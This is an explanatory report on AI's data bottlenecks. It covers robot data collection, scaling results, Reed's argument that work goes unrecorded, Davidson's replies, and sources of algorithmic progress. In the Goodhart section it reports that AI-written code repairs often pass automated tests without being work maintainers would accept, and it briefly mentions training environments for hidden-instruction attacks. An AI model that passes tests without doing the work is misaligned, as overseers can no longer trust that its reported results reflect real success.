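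A robot arm bolted to a factory floor can use a large computer in the next room, but robot developers are still short of data.

### How robots get experience

According to Patel, a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours. The person and the robot's software control the same motors, so if the person can make the arm do a job, the hardware can't be what prevents the software from doing it. The person does, however, have a lifetime of experience handling objects.

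Developers collect experience for robots in four main ways:

| Method | How fast it yields data | What the developer pays for | What the data lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote operation | At most one hour per operator per hour | An operator and a robot | The speed of a person working by hand |
| Cameras and other devices worn by people | One hour per worker per hour | Devices, pay and checking | The robot's own movements and forces |
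| Simulation | As fast as the chips allow | Chips, and engineers to build scenes | Accurate contact between objects |
| Practice on real robots | One hour per robot per hour, including nights | Robots, repairs and people to reset the scene | A reliable score for each attempt, in many tasks |

One of the largest collections of recorded physical activity belongs to the American startup Generalist. Sacra, which researches private companies for investors, reports that Generalist trained its GEN-1 model on more than half a million hours of such recordings, from devices worn by people doing everyday tasks and from robots in homes, warehouses and workplaces. A thousand people working 40 hours a week could produce half a million hours in three months. At an assumed $20 an hour, they would earn $10 million. If they collected the data by operating robots remotely, they would also need a thousand robots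 for those three months.

GEN-1's half a million hours of experience equal about 86 years of waking life, only about four times what a 20-year-old has had. A large language model, by contrast, is trained on tens of thousands of times as many words as a 20-year-old has encountered. GEN-1's lead in relevant practice is more than fourfold, because people spend much of the day not handling objects. Yet it does simple tasks, while a 20-year-old can learn to run a kitchen. The number of hours alone can't explain this difference, though the kind of experience also differs, since people choose what to touch and feel the result, while the model mostly learns from what others did.

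### What another ten thousand hours buys

Researchers have started to measure how a robot's success grows with data. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) first trained robot models on different amounts of film from cameras that people wore. Every model then got the same further training and took the same test, a set of simulated two-armed tasks called RoboTwin. Success followed a simple formula:

success rate = a + b × log₁₀(hours of film)

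Without any video of people, the model succeeded 69.5% of the time. With 100 hours of it, the success rate rose to 71.2%, and with 10,000 hours, to 80.0%. Each tenfold increase in video therefore added about 4.4 percentage points, which is the value of b. The gains were larger in scenes unlike those in the robot's own demonstrations.

If this trend continued, 90% success would take about 1.9 million hours and 99% would take about 210 million, which is a year's full-time work for 100,000 people. If a refinement halved both figures, 99% would still take about 110 times as many hours as 90%.

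Another experiment had much more hopeful results. *WLA³* (2026) trained the same model on 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours of mixed data, and its success rate rose from 57.6% to 65.9% and then 81.9%. The second doubling nearly halved the failures. If every further doubling halved them, the model would reach 99% with about 360,000 hours, which is less than Generalist already has. The two studies used different tests, and three points are too few to establish a trend. Still, their projections of the data needed for 99% success differ by a factor of nearly 600, so neither is reliable.

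*A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) also found steady improvement on 25 tasks and three types of robot as the data from real robots grew from 3,000 to 20,000 hours. None of these curves has visibly flattened, which favours the view that incremental improvement will be enough.

The kind of data matters as well. According to *RoboPocket* (2026), which describes a way to collect demonstrations with a phone, earlier work by Hu and colleagues found that adding new rooms and objects helped robots cope with unfamiliar ones significantly more than adding demonstrations in the same room. For its own test, the RoboPocket team recorded 1,600 demonstrations of people arranging a computer mouse on a mouse pad, with 25 for each of two pairs of objects in each of 32 settings.

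However, training a robot in more varied settings may not make it more precise. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) treats working in new conditions and getting better at a particular skill as largely separate problems. For example, a robot trained in ten thousand kitchens could still be too clumsy to thread a needle.

### A new task in an hour, or in one try

Once a model has this background, it can learn a new task from little data. Generalist's *GEN-1* reports an average success rate of 99% on simple tasks with about one hour of robot data for each result, compared with 64% for earlier models. Elite Robots (2026), which supplied robot arms for the project, reports that the robots stacked blocks more than 1,800 times and folded boxes more than 200 times without human intervention.

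If those trials were independent and typical, 1,800 successes in a row would put the true failure rate below about 1 in 600 with 95% confidence. For the 200 boxes, the limit is about 1 in 67. Both companies have an interest in the product, so equally good results in a customer's factory would be better evidence. Even a 99% success rate may not be enough for the job in Karur, because somebody would have to find the failures. A robot that packed an apron a minute would spoil about five in an eight-hour shift.

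Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* goes further by using a demonstration as a prompt. A person shows the task once, and the robot tries it without retraining. This is in-context learning applied to movement. The technology site tbreak reports that it worked 59% of the time on average across ten tasks, such as opening jars, unzipping pencil pouches and taking money from a purse. Ten small adjustments to the parameters, using five minutes of data, raised the average to 83%. Generalist says it did nothing specifically to teach this ability, which emerged during eight months of training on physical data.

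These results count against Patel's claim that each additional skill takes a great deal of data even after a model is educated. Five minutes is less time than many people need to teach a colleague. But the tasks are short and simple, and the model's memory for video covers 30 seconds, too little to hold a demonstration of an afternoon's work.

Robots also improve through their own practice, as in Guo and colleagues' experiment, where most of the gain did not depend on imagined attempts. Practice can correct mistakes that no human demonstrator makes, such as closing the claw a centimetre too early. Practice is slow for the reasons in the table, and if a robot drops a glass, someone has to sweep up before the next attempt.

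### Why a simulated mug isn't enough

Simulation would remove most of these costs if the skills a robot learned in it carried over to real objects. Martin Hebert, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, says in ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) that picking up a coffee mug involves the shape of the world, the movement of the hand and the contact with the cup. The contact is the hard part to simulate.

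Suppose a robot holds a mug between two fingers, each pressing with a force F. Friction keeps the mug from falling if

2 × μ × F ≥ weight of the mug

Here μ, the coefficient of friction, measures how well the fingers grip the surface. A 400-gram mug weighs about 4 newtons. If the simulator sets μ at 0.5, each finger needs to press with at least 4 newtons, and a robot that practises there might settle on 5 to be safe. A real mug, wet from the sink, might have a μ of 0.2. The 5-newton grip would support only 2 newtons, half the mug's weight, and the mug would fall. Always pressing with 10 newtons would hold the mug but might crush a paper cup.

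Developers often vary the friction randomly in simulation so that the robot doesn't rely on one value. The robot may then learn to press harder when it detects a slip. But this works only if a simulated slip produces the same sensor readings as a real one. Real friction also changes with dust, worn rubber and how the fingertip bends. An apron is harder to simulate than a mug because cloth folds differently each time and clings to the plastic.

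Driving avoids most of this problem because a car's only regular contact is between its tyres and the road, and drivers try to avoid any other. Waymo's simulator mainly has to show what the sensors would detect and how other road users would behave, so its usefulness is little evidence of how well simulating robot hands would work.

Generalist has partly overcome the gap between simulation and reality. Its GEN-1.5 model can control a real robot when given a demonstration recorded entirely in simulation as a prompt, although its original training included no simulated data. A likely explanation is that the model learns what to do from the prompt and has already learned from real recordings how objects respond to touch. If so, simulation can supply new tasks without modelling friction accurately.

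### What would count as learning a job?

A convincing test would give a robot roughly the training a factory gives a new packer, with an experienced worker to show the job, a few days of practice, and corrections after mistakes. Its developers could train it beforehand on anything except that job or a close copy, but would have to count all practice on the real task, including attempts in their own laboratory and practice by any extra copies of the robot. The robot should then work full shifts at about the new packer's speed and error rate, even with torn bags, unfamiliar apron sizes and a table that somebody has moved.

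Generalist's current process still falls short of this. Its staff choose a workflow with the customer, recreate it at Generalist's premises with the customer's parts, and adapt the model there. An hour of robot data is very little, but that figure doesn't include the engineers' work.

The robot would also have to keep what it learns. *Teach and Grow* (2026) points out that existing scaling laws mostly describe how robots improve before deployment, or how extra computation helps with a single attempt. They don't cover how a working robot turns new experience into lasting skills and uses them to learn the next task. A person who has packed aprons for a month needs only a few minutes of instruction to start packing shirts. A robot should also need less teaching for shirts than it did for aprons, and still be able to pack aprons afterwards.

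## What if the data needed has never been recorded?

In *The Goodhart Singularity* (May 2026), Reed argues that AI developers have no useful records of how people do most kinds of work. The internet has plenty of advice on running a restaurant, but hardly any of it records what a manager did hour by hour and what happened as a result. Reed writes that even enormous gains in data efficiency achieve nothing "if the sum of relevant data is 0".

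Suppose a job takes D examples to learn, a better method divides that number by k, and A examples exist. The learner then has enough if

k ≥ D / A

If D is a million and A is a hundred, the method has to be 10,000 times as data-efficient, which is within the range of some estimates of the gap between people and machines. If A is zero, no value of k is large enough. Reed's argument therefore depends on whether A really is zero and how hard it would be to raise.

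Reed treats programming as the main exception, because the code on the web is the work itself. He guesses that without the internet, AI developers would have needed tens of billions of hours of human labour to make AI as good at programming as it is now. Ten billion hours is a year's full-time work for five million people. He thinks AI developers now face the same lack of recorded work in most other jobs.

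### Chess commentary and chess games

Reed compares present training to teaching AlphaZero chess from commentary instead of games. Kamlish, Chocron and McCarthy (2019) tried something close to this in *SentiMATE*. They collected about 15,000 moves that players had praised or criticised on chess websites, and trained a network to predict from the board before and after a move whether the comment would be favourable. Their program won 81 of 100 games against an opponent that moved at random. It also beat DeepChess, a program trained on over a million moves, when DeepChess could look only one move ahead. But their program had trouble delivering checkmate, so the researchers decided each game by a chess engine's assessment of the position after 40 moves.

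General-purpose language models now play chess far better. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) estimated ratings of 2071 for GPT-5.6-Sol and 2201 for Gemini-3.1-Pro, on a scale where the median grandmaster has 2730. On ChessBenchLLM, an online leaderboard with a slightly different scale, the newer Gemini 4 Carbon had reached 2243 by November 2026, after 13 games.

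Bhaskar and colleagues also joined a small language model to a network built to play chess, and the combination reached a rating of 2697. Under the usual rating formula, a player rated d points below an opponent can expect to score 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)) points per game. Gemini-3.1-Pro is rated 496 points lower than the combination, so it would score about 5% of the possible points against it. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) reports an estimated rating of 2630 for a language model trained on chess data.

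This fits Reed's claim that a system needs records of a task to become very good at it. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the web also holds millions of recorded games, and the general models have probably read many of them. Chess also differs from most work in that anyone who knows the rules can have a computer play as many new games as they need, which is how AlphaZero learned. So the argument applies only where no program can supply the missing practice, and Reed gives two reasons to think this is true of most jobs.

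### Can a system grade its own work?

Suppose a company's AI researchers want their next model to be better at running restaurants. They can write a test of restaurant management, but without a restaurant they can't find out whether a higher score leads to better dinners. The essay's title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target.

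Reed's evidence comes from SWE-bench, a test in which models repair real software. He writes that human maintainers would reject almost half of the repairs that AI graders accept. But the study behind this claim, METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), used automated tests as the grader. Four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written repairs without being told who had written each one, and would have rejected about half of those that passed the tests. That figure is adjusted for the maintainers' strictness, since they accepted only 68% of a sample of human repairs that the projects had adopted.

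METR does not regard this as a fundamental limit. The models had one attempt each and no feedback, and none was newer than late 2025. The result shows that models can pass a test without doing useful work even in programming, where data are plentiful, but it doesn't show that this gap is unavoidable.

*The Judge Knows When It Knows* (Dooskin, 2026) gives a better example of a system that can't measure its own accuracy. Dooskin works for Squoosh, a company that simulates online shoppers. Squoosh showed a Google model screenshots of two versions of a web page and had it guess many times which one had won a real trial with customers. In 33 trials all the guesses agreed. An earlier panel with different settings had also been unanimous in 31 of those trials, and had picked the same winner each time. Yet the unanimous guesses did no better than chance. Thirty-three trials are few, but the agreement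 clearly came from a shared assumption about what good web pages look like, and more runs would only have repeated it.

Davidson points out that setting a hard problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving it. Better models can also find faults in the tests. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* describes coding tests that are too strict because their authors wrote them for one particular solution, and reports that such flaws have become easier to detect. A careful reader can find that kind of fault in the test and the code, but rereading a restaurant test won't reveal that diners dislike the food.

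### Can past choices predict new ones?

Reed's second reason, which he calls more speculative, comes from the economists Friedrich Hayek and Ludwig von Mises. Some facts don't exist until people act. For example, the number of people who will buy a new product at a given price isn't stored anywhere, even in the buyers' heads, so a company can't collect it in advance. Reed compares this to Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about twelve hours. He spends weeks planning his strategy, which is useless within about five minutes because the other players have plans too.

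This isn't true of all preferences, because models trained on old text can sometimes predict how people will respond to new products. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Maier, Rismal and colleagues, 2025) used 57 surveys in which 9,300 Americans had rated ideas for personal care products. A language model played a customer of a given age and income, looked at a product idea and wrote a sentence about whether it would buy the product. A program turned the sentence into a rating from 1 to 5 by comparing it with reference sentences.

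Two groups of real people don't rank products identically, so the researchers split the human panels in half and measured the correlation between the halves. The simulated customers reached about 90% of that correlation, without any training on the surveys. Maier and colleagues credit the many discussions of such products on the web, and don't expect the method to work where people have written little. They also measured what people said they would buy, which often differs from what people actually buy.

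Online shops measure actual behaviour with A/B tests, in which they show two versions of a page to different visitors and count the sales. Dooskin's screenshot experiment used 330 of these and scored the guesses with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (share correct − share expected by chance) / (1 − share expected by chance)

The correction matters because the new version had won 76% of the collection's trials with a clear winner. A program that always picked the new version would be right 76% of the time but have a kappa of 0. The model's kappa was 0.14. On the trials with statistically significant results, it was 0.11, which could be due to chance. A more expensive model did no better, and neither did 15 human experts, who agreed with one another far more than with the customers.

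Five months later the same company reported much better results with a different kind of data. Pasula, Dramiga and colleagues (2026), in *Squoosh Bench*, trained a model on records of people browsing and had it simulate 1,000 shoppers for each version of a page. In 84% of 318 past A/B tests, the model correctly predicted whether the old page won, the new page won or there was no clear result. The best general-purpose model was right on 61.6%. The new page won 137 of the tests, so always guessing the same outcome would have been right at most 57% of the time.

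Squoosh has a commercial interest in this result because it sells these forecasts, but the result supports one half of Reed's argument and undermines the other. The general models were trained on what people write about web design, while the better model was trained on what shoppers do, which is the difference between describing a task and recording it. But records of past behaviour also predicted how people would respond to pages they had never seen, so their preferences were easier to know than Reed suggests.

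Such forecasts can replace many trials. A shop that tested only the 126 new pages the model predicted would win would have found 118 of the 137 winners with 40% of the tests. It would still have had to wait more than three weeks for each result.

In *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026), Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren of Spotify used a language model to predict how changes to headlines affected readers. The raw predictions captured only 39% of the real effect, and adjusting them with data on human readers closed the gap. But the adjustment is valid only if the model's answers keep the same relation to people's behaviour. For new kinds of change, where the method would save the most work, researchers generally can't confirm this without testing the change on people.

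The argument about unformed preferences therefore holds for new kinds of things, such as the first product of its type, and for situations where rivals respond to each move. It is much weaker for a new version of a familiar product, such as another toothpaste. Records made before AI arrived may also go out of date, because the use of AI changes which tasks people still need done, a point Reed credits to Herbie Bradley.

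### What an apprentice sees

In his Forethought article, Davidson replies that even if the internet has no data on a job, people are still doing it somewhere. A new employee learns the job by watching colleagues and trying it, without reading millions of examples. An AI that learned as efficiently as a person would need no more data than the employee gets, and cameras and screen recorders can capture that data. The recordings could be as messy as ordinary work, and once they exist, A in the formula is no longer zero.

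Reed accepts that an AI company might build factories and pay workers to wear cameras and motion sensors. He thinks progress would then depend on how quickly the company could take part in the physical economy, which would be very expensive. He told Transformer that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera, explained the work aloud and answered the AI's questions, collecting enough data to start would take months. The first attempt would fail, and researchers would need more time to learn how to use such data. He expects these delays to add several years.

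Davidson's estimate assumes that the efficient learner already exists, while Reed describes what happens without one. Apprentices also learn from having their own mistakes corrected, which a film of experts can't provide. When a new packer folds an apron badly, a colleague notices and shows them how to do it properly. An AI would need some time in the job to get that feedback, even if it learned as fast as a person.

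### Who would hand over the recordings?

A company may refuse to share its know-how with an AI developer, because that know-how often protects it from competitors. If it shares this know-how, its rivals may soon be able to rent the same skill. That is why developers now win business by promising never to train on customers' data.

One solution that Davidson suggests is to pay for the data. Data from one firm may be worth more across the whole economy than the firm could ever earn from it, so a developer could offer more than the firm's expected future profits, perhaps in shares. But the firm's managers may overvalue their data or simply want to keep running the business. They may also gain by holding out, as an invented example in a footnote to the Forethought article shows. Three companies in the sandwich industry supply bread, butter and cheese, and each makes $1 a year:

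| Who sells their data | Industry profit | Each seller gets | The one that holds out gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $3 | – | – |
| Two companies | $5 | $0.50 | $4 |
| All three | $9 | $3 | – |

All three would gain if they all sold. But once two have agreed, the third does better by refusing, and no pair wants to end up with $0.50 each. Davidson isn't sure how realistic this is.

He puts more hope in exclusive deals. The developer trains a copy of its model on one firm's data, and only that firm can use the copy. The firm keeps its advantage, which now lies in an AI instead of its staff. The model learns more slowly because the developer can't combine data from many firms. Four months of recordings from twenty packers at one factory would provide less than seven years of experience, compared with about 333 years from a thousand packers across the industry.

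Seven years of data is plenty for a learner that needs a few weeks, as a person does, but of little use to one that needs centuries. Better data efficiency would therefore also ease the problem of data ownership, because a firm could train a useful model without sharing anything with competitors. With present methods, developers need firms to pool their data, which is what firms least want to do.

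Even with an exclusive deal, a firm has to trust the developer to keep its promise. Employees may also refuse to train their own replacement if they know they are doing so, though nobody told the workers at the factory in Karur. Laws on customer data may cause delays too, but Davidson doubts they would be long, since firms already let cloud companies process such data and could do the training on their own computers. He also thinks competition would wear down resistance once one firm in an industry had adopted AI. This is plausible for a factory that packs aprons, but less so for a hospital or a tax office.

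### When few people have the skill

Where recordings don't exist or don't help, developers can pay experts to build practice tasks. Reed cites the company Mechanize, which describes one engineer spending a week on one practice environment to fix one weakness in a model. This requires enough people who know the field, and the shortage Peter McIntyre describes of specialists in hidden malicious instructions suggests that developers can't always find them, even with money to spend. McIntyre sells such environments and has a reason to stress how hard they are to make, but he would presumably rather have enough specialists to sell more of them.

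Suppose a skill needs 10,000 practice tasks, and only fifty people in the world can write them, at one a week each. Working fifty weeks a year, they would need four years. If a model could learn the skill from a tenth as many tasks, they could write enough in about five months, and no extra specialists would have to be trained.

Transformer reports that simply recording the same fifty people at work would probably produce data too unstructured for present methods, though McIntyre thinks this limitation may eventually ease. An environment comes with a clear task and a way to score it, while a recording of someone's afternoon includes phone calls, lunch and abandoned ideas. Present methods probably can't pick out the parts that matter, as a person watching could.

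### Going beyond the best human work

Paying experts has another limit, which Davidson calls the human-quality ceiling. It is roughly the quality of the best data a developer can easily get from skilled people or their existing work. Below that ceiling, better data already exist in some form, and the developer only has to extract them, for example by throwing out bad examples or paying people who do the job well to show how. For one project, OpenAI reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models.

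Above the human ceiling there is nobody to copy, so an AI has to make the better examples itself. One way is to work out a better answer by thinking for a long time, then train on that answer until it can give it quickly. Bhaskar and colleagues' chess system improved this way. It started from explanations written by GPT-5.6-Sol, then repeatedly examined the positions that its best candidate moves would lead to, combined what it found into a better explanation and trained on that. Over seven rounds its rating rose from 1782 to 2697, well above GPT-5.6-Sol's. It is still slightly weaker than the median grandmaster, so it hasn't passed the human ceiling. It also had a superhuman chess engine to check its moves, and a restaurant manager has nothing like that.

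Experts can help a little above the ceiling too, by setting problems that they can't solve but whose answers they can check.

Davidson expects progress in AI research to slow down once, at the ceiling, and then continue to accelerate. In his example, if no data had to be made from scratch, AI would take four months to get from human level to somewhat above it, and one more month to reach superintelligence. If making the data lengthens each step by half, the steps take six months and six weeks, so the second is still four times as fast as the first. He would be surprised if these data problems more than doubled the total time.

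The conclusion assumes that the penalty stays the same. Suppose each step would otherwise take a fraction r of the time of the one before, and the penalty grows by a factor g at every step. Progress then accelerates only if

g × r < 1

With Davidson's numbers, r is 0.25, so the penalty would have to quadruple at each step to stop the acceleration. If r were 0.8, growth of 25% per step would be enough. The penalty might well grow, because checking an answer can also become harder as the work moves further beyond what any person understands. Davidson gives no measurement of r or the penalty.

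He also mentions a more optimistic view, in which data get gradually harder to improve as they approach the ceiling. Developers would then already be facing part of the penalty, and progress might speed up once they are past it. He prefers the first view, but notes that data in many areas are already close to the ceiling. If progress there hasn't slowed, the effect is probably small.

All of this concerns AI research, where the developer owns the workplace and can try an idea the same day. A company that wanted an AI to run hospitals better than the best hospital managers would face the same limit, but it would not own the hospitals or be able to try ideas in them so quickly.

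### What better learning can replace

The kinds of missing data call for different remedies:

| What is missing | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Examples that only a few experts can write | Attacks with hidden instructions | Mostly better learning, which needs fewer of them |
| Any record of work that people do every day | Packing aprons | Both: permission to record, and a learner that manages with one firm's recordings |
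| Reactions to a variation on something familiar | A new page in an online shop | Records of past behaviour, with a live trial to check the best candidates |
| Reactions to something new in kind | The first product of its type | Access to the world: somebody has to sell it |
| Work better than anyone has done, with a reliable checker | Mathematical proofs | Often only more computing power |
| Work better than anyone has done, judged by its results | Running a hospital | Both, and time for the results to appear |

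Reed's zero fairly describes how much data AI companies have for many jobs, but in most of those jobs the amount would soon rise if the people doing the work agreed to record it. Reaching a useful amount would then depend on k, so data efficiency still matters. Reed's argument adds access as a second requirement, which researchers in a data centre can't meet through better ideas alone. Only the fourth and sixth rows need information about events that haven't happened yet.

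## What would count as a breakthrough, and which are being attempted?

Between 2012 and 2023, developers learned to train language models with far less computing power. Two changes explain most of the gain researchers have been able to reconstruct. Better training text probably explains much of the rest, while small refinements have contributed surprisingly little in total. Several laboratories have raised large sums to find the next big change, but there is still little experimental evidence for most of the candidates.

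### Where past gains came from

The usual starting point is the statistical study *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), in which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues used results from more than 200 language models to estimate how much of the improvement came from better methods and how much from more computing power. They estimated that better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given loss about every eight months, making training about 22,000 times as efficient over roughly a decade. They concluded that growth in computing power had mattered even more.

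The total may be far too high. Whitfill (2025) points out in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that the data omit some of what makes one laboratory's methods better than another's, and that a laboratory's methods may influence how much computing power it uses. If so, the statistics can't cleanly separate the effect of better methods from the effect of more computing power. Anson Ho, one of the original team, calls this potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal" in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, and accepts that the true rate could be as much as nine times slower.

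In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the individual inventions behind the total. They trained small language models, swapped one component at a time for its older version, and measured how much more computing power the model then needed to reach the same loss. Most of the newer components reduced the computing power needed by less than a factor of two. All of them together, including the switch to the Transformer, reduced it 7.9-fold, less than the 21.7-fold expected from multiplying the separate savings, because improvements that look independent often fix the same problem.

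Then the team compared the Transformer with its main predecessor, the LSTM, at several sizes. An LSTM reads text one word at a time and carries forward a summary of what it has read, whereas a Transformer can look back directly at any earlier word. The LSTM needed about eight times as much computing power as the Transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolating to the computing budgets of 2023 gives even an early Transformer a 352-fold advantage.

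The other large change corrected a 2020 rule that had led developers to train very large models on relatively little text. The Chinchilla law showed that smaller models trained on more text would do better, which at 2023 budgets cut the compute needed by another factor of 3.7. Everything else cut it by a factor of 2.6. The combined gain is about 3,360-fold, or 11.7 doublings, and the two large changes supplied 10.4 of them (88%).

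This reconstruction depends heavily on the extrapolation. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the 352-fold figure assumes that a trend holds as computing power grows roughly another 100,000-fold. The result is also 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold estimate, so something the team didn't test, such as better data, may explain the difference.

### The case for data

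AI researcher Beren Millidge thinks most algorithmic progress comes from better data. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) compares Meta's Llama 2 with the later Chinese model Qwen3, which performs far better despite having nearly the same design and training set-up. Llama 2 learned mostly from random web pages, while Qwen3's developers gave it vast amounts of generated mathematics, code and quiz questions resembling the tests used to compare models. Millidge likens this to drilling a child for an exam, so part of the gain may not extend beyond those tests.

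Millidge admitted to having no detailed evidence and suggested getting some by training old and new model designs on old and new text. Patel and Han (2026) ran a version of this experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They trained small models using seven public model recipes and seven public text collections, dated from 2019 to 2025, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. Switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text reduced the computing power needed 12-fold, and switching recipes reduced it 3.7-fold. Their annual figure for both changes together implies a combined reduction of only about 15-fold, well short of the 44-fold that multiplying the two would give.

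The two experiments roughly agree on the effect of small refinements, at 3.7-fold and 2.6-fold, but Gundlach and colleagues credit a change of design while Patel and Han credit data. Their conclusions differ because Patel and Han's experiment included, from the start, both of the large changes that Gundlach and colleagues identified. Its oldest recipe was GPT-2, which is already a Transformer, and Patel and Han chose the best balance of text and parameters for every model.

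Patel and Han add that much of the work on model design has gone into keeping very large training runs stable, since they tend to break down, and that saving computing power was not the refinements' main use. They also suspect that careful filtering of training data helps small models more than large ones, which have enough capacity to absorb some low-quality data.

More recent estimates of the overall pace are much higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) found that the computing power needed to match an existing level of ability fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. That includes post-training, and developers who are catching up can train on the answers of a more advanced model. Ho guesses about tenfold a year, with a range of 2 to 50, but finds this hard to explain. At tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3, which came out nearly six years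 after GPT-2, should be about a million times as efficient, and their designs don't look different enough to account for that.

### Saving computing power can cost data

All these studies measure computing power, not data, so their results can't be compared directly with the gap in data efficiency between people and machines, but a rough conversion is possible. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens of training text. If developers keep the same number of tokens per parameter, computing power rises with the square of the amount of text. A method that cuts computing power by a factor of k then cuts the text by a factor of only √k.

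By this conversion, the eight-month halving that Ho and colleagues found, equivalent to a 2.8-fold gain a year, becomes a 1.7-fold gain a year in data efficiency. The 2.1-fold yearly gain in the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues becomes 1.45-fold. A thousandfold gap would take 13 years to close at 1.7-fold a year and 19 years at 1.45-fold.

Even these figures are generous, because the Chinchilla correction made models less data-efficient. Under the law's original exponents, a model so oversized that it uses 3.7 times the necessary computing power has 16 times the ideal number of parameters, but it needs less than a quarter of the text to reach the same loss. Correcting the mistake saved computing power but required about four times as much text.

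Filtering can also make AI development seem to need less data than it does. If a filter keeps one web page in ten, the model reads less, but people still had to write all ten pages. Similarly, discarding the worst nine of every ten recordings makes training a robot cheaper, but somebody in Karur still had to pack aprons for all ten. Patel and Han note that most of the collections they tested are selections from the same scrape of the web, so developers can repeat this kind of progress only a limited number of times.

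### Two breakthroughs made from known parts

This report defines a breakthrough as a change in how the amount of data needed grows with skill, or in where the learner's experience comes from. The Transformer meets a similar standard for computing power, because its advantage over the LSTM grows as computing power increases. None of these studies measured whether it also changed how data needs grow with skill.

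Yet the Transformer's parts were mostly familiar. Researchers had added attention, the mechanism for looking back at relevant words, to translation programs about three years earlier, and other teams had already developed the shortcuts between layers that make deep networks trainable. The best models' losses did not drop suddenly when the Transformer arrived in 2017. Ho and colleagues compared progress before and after various dates and found a pronounced difference only for 2017, but they did not consider the overall pattern strong evidence of a drastic acceleration.

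One change of this kind can produce years of apparently steady progress. Suppose a developer trains the same improved Transformer every year, increasing only the computing power. Its efficiency would rise by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, by Gundlach and colleagues' calculation, but wouldn't rise at all relative to an ordinary Transformer. A smooth efficiency curve is therefore consistent with either many small inventions or a single large one.

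A small test can easily underrate a method. The Transformer's advantage, for example, was only about eightfold at the easier target. Small tests can also overrate a method, as with the artificial patterns that helped models with 100 million tokens of text but were useless at a billion.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards combines even older parts. Algorithms that reinforce successful attempts and programs that check answers both date from the last century. Millidge considers the switch to this method the main truly algorithmic advance of recent years, but attributes it partly to data, which had finally made pre-trained models good enough to earn a reward occasionally. Ho and Berg, cited by Gundlach and colleagues, estimate that reasoning models bring about the same benefit as using ten times the computing power for pre-training.

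By the definition, this was a breakthrough in the source of experience. But it did not obviously improve data efficiency, and it depended on years of incremental work on pre-training. So anyone who predicts that "incremental improvement" will be enough has to decide whether that includes the new methods it makes possible.

### Does invention move by small steps?

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI on the forum LessWrong, argues that new technology does not come from gradually improving the old. Evolution can turn one organism into a very different one through small changes because both have genomes and every organism in between can survive. Training works similarly, since small adjustments to a network's parameters can turn one program into another. Technologies share no equivalent of genomes or parameters, so small changes can't turn one into another. Nobody invented the aeroplane by improving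 carriages, or the atomic bomb by adjusting TNT. On this view, general intelligence will come from a line of research that is now out of favour, not from tinkering with language models.

Critics on the forum replied that small gains can accumulate without any continuous path between designs. In one speedrun, 21 innovations together made training a small language model 15 times as fast and changed almost every part of the program. The critics also doubted the examples, saying that early cars were only slightly better than horses and that the first refrigerators contaminated the ice with ammonia.

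Ruthenis then withdrew part of the claim about a common material but kept the main point, that the best technology of one period often doesn't develop from the best of the previous period. Cars, for example, improved gradually but didn't develop from horses. A new approach may be promising but perform badly at first, improve for years with little attention, and reach the market when it is marginally better than the old one. Performance then rises smoothly even though the design has been replaced. In AI, this happened with machine translation, where neural networks overtook complex hand-built systems within a few years from 2014.

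This version of the argument is more persuasive, and it suggests looking for a method that is still worse than language models at most things but improves faster with each addition of data. Steady progress on benchmarks would not be evidence against the view that language models will soon be replaced. Ruthenis's argument gives no way to identify such a method among the unfashionable ones, most of which stay unfashionable for good reason.

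### LeCun's choice of what to predict

LeCun is pursuing one such method at his company, AMI Labs, which launched in March 2026. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) puts its funding at $1.03 billion. He argues that language models learn from the wrong material. According to Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026), he believes a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online. In a lecture quoted by Fortune (2026), he said present systems are "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world".

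Yann LeCun's JEPA design would change both the training data, to video, and the prediction target, to an abstract summary of the scene. The new target creates a problem that language models don't have. Because the network produces its own targets, it can turn every scene into the same few numbers and predict them perfectly without learning anything. Developers need an extra rule to prevent this. In V-JEPA 2, for example, the network predicts the output of a slowly changing copy of itself.

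V-JEPA 2's success with very few robot recordings is some evidence that the approach saves data. According to Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM*, a study that LeCun and Randall Balestriero posted in October 2026 shows that a small model well supplied with data forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size. But a better picture doesn't guarantee better actions. Four of the Pong agents played well despite poor world models, so the study would be stronger evidence if the small model also performed a task better. Tech Times reports that papers from LeCun's circle in May supported his choice of target but also showed that current models are still brittle.

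In VentureBeat's *Three ways AI is learning to understand the physical world*, LeCun says of systems that plan with a world model that "the only thing they can do is accomplish those goals" that people give them. But these systems can only choose actions that their world model predicts will work. If the model is wrong about friction, a robot may drop a mug even though it is pursuing the goal it was given.

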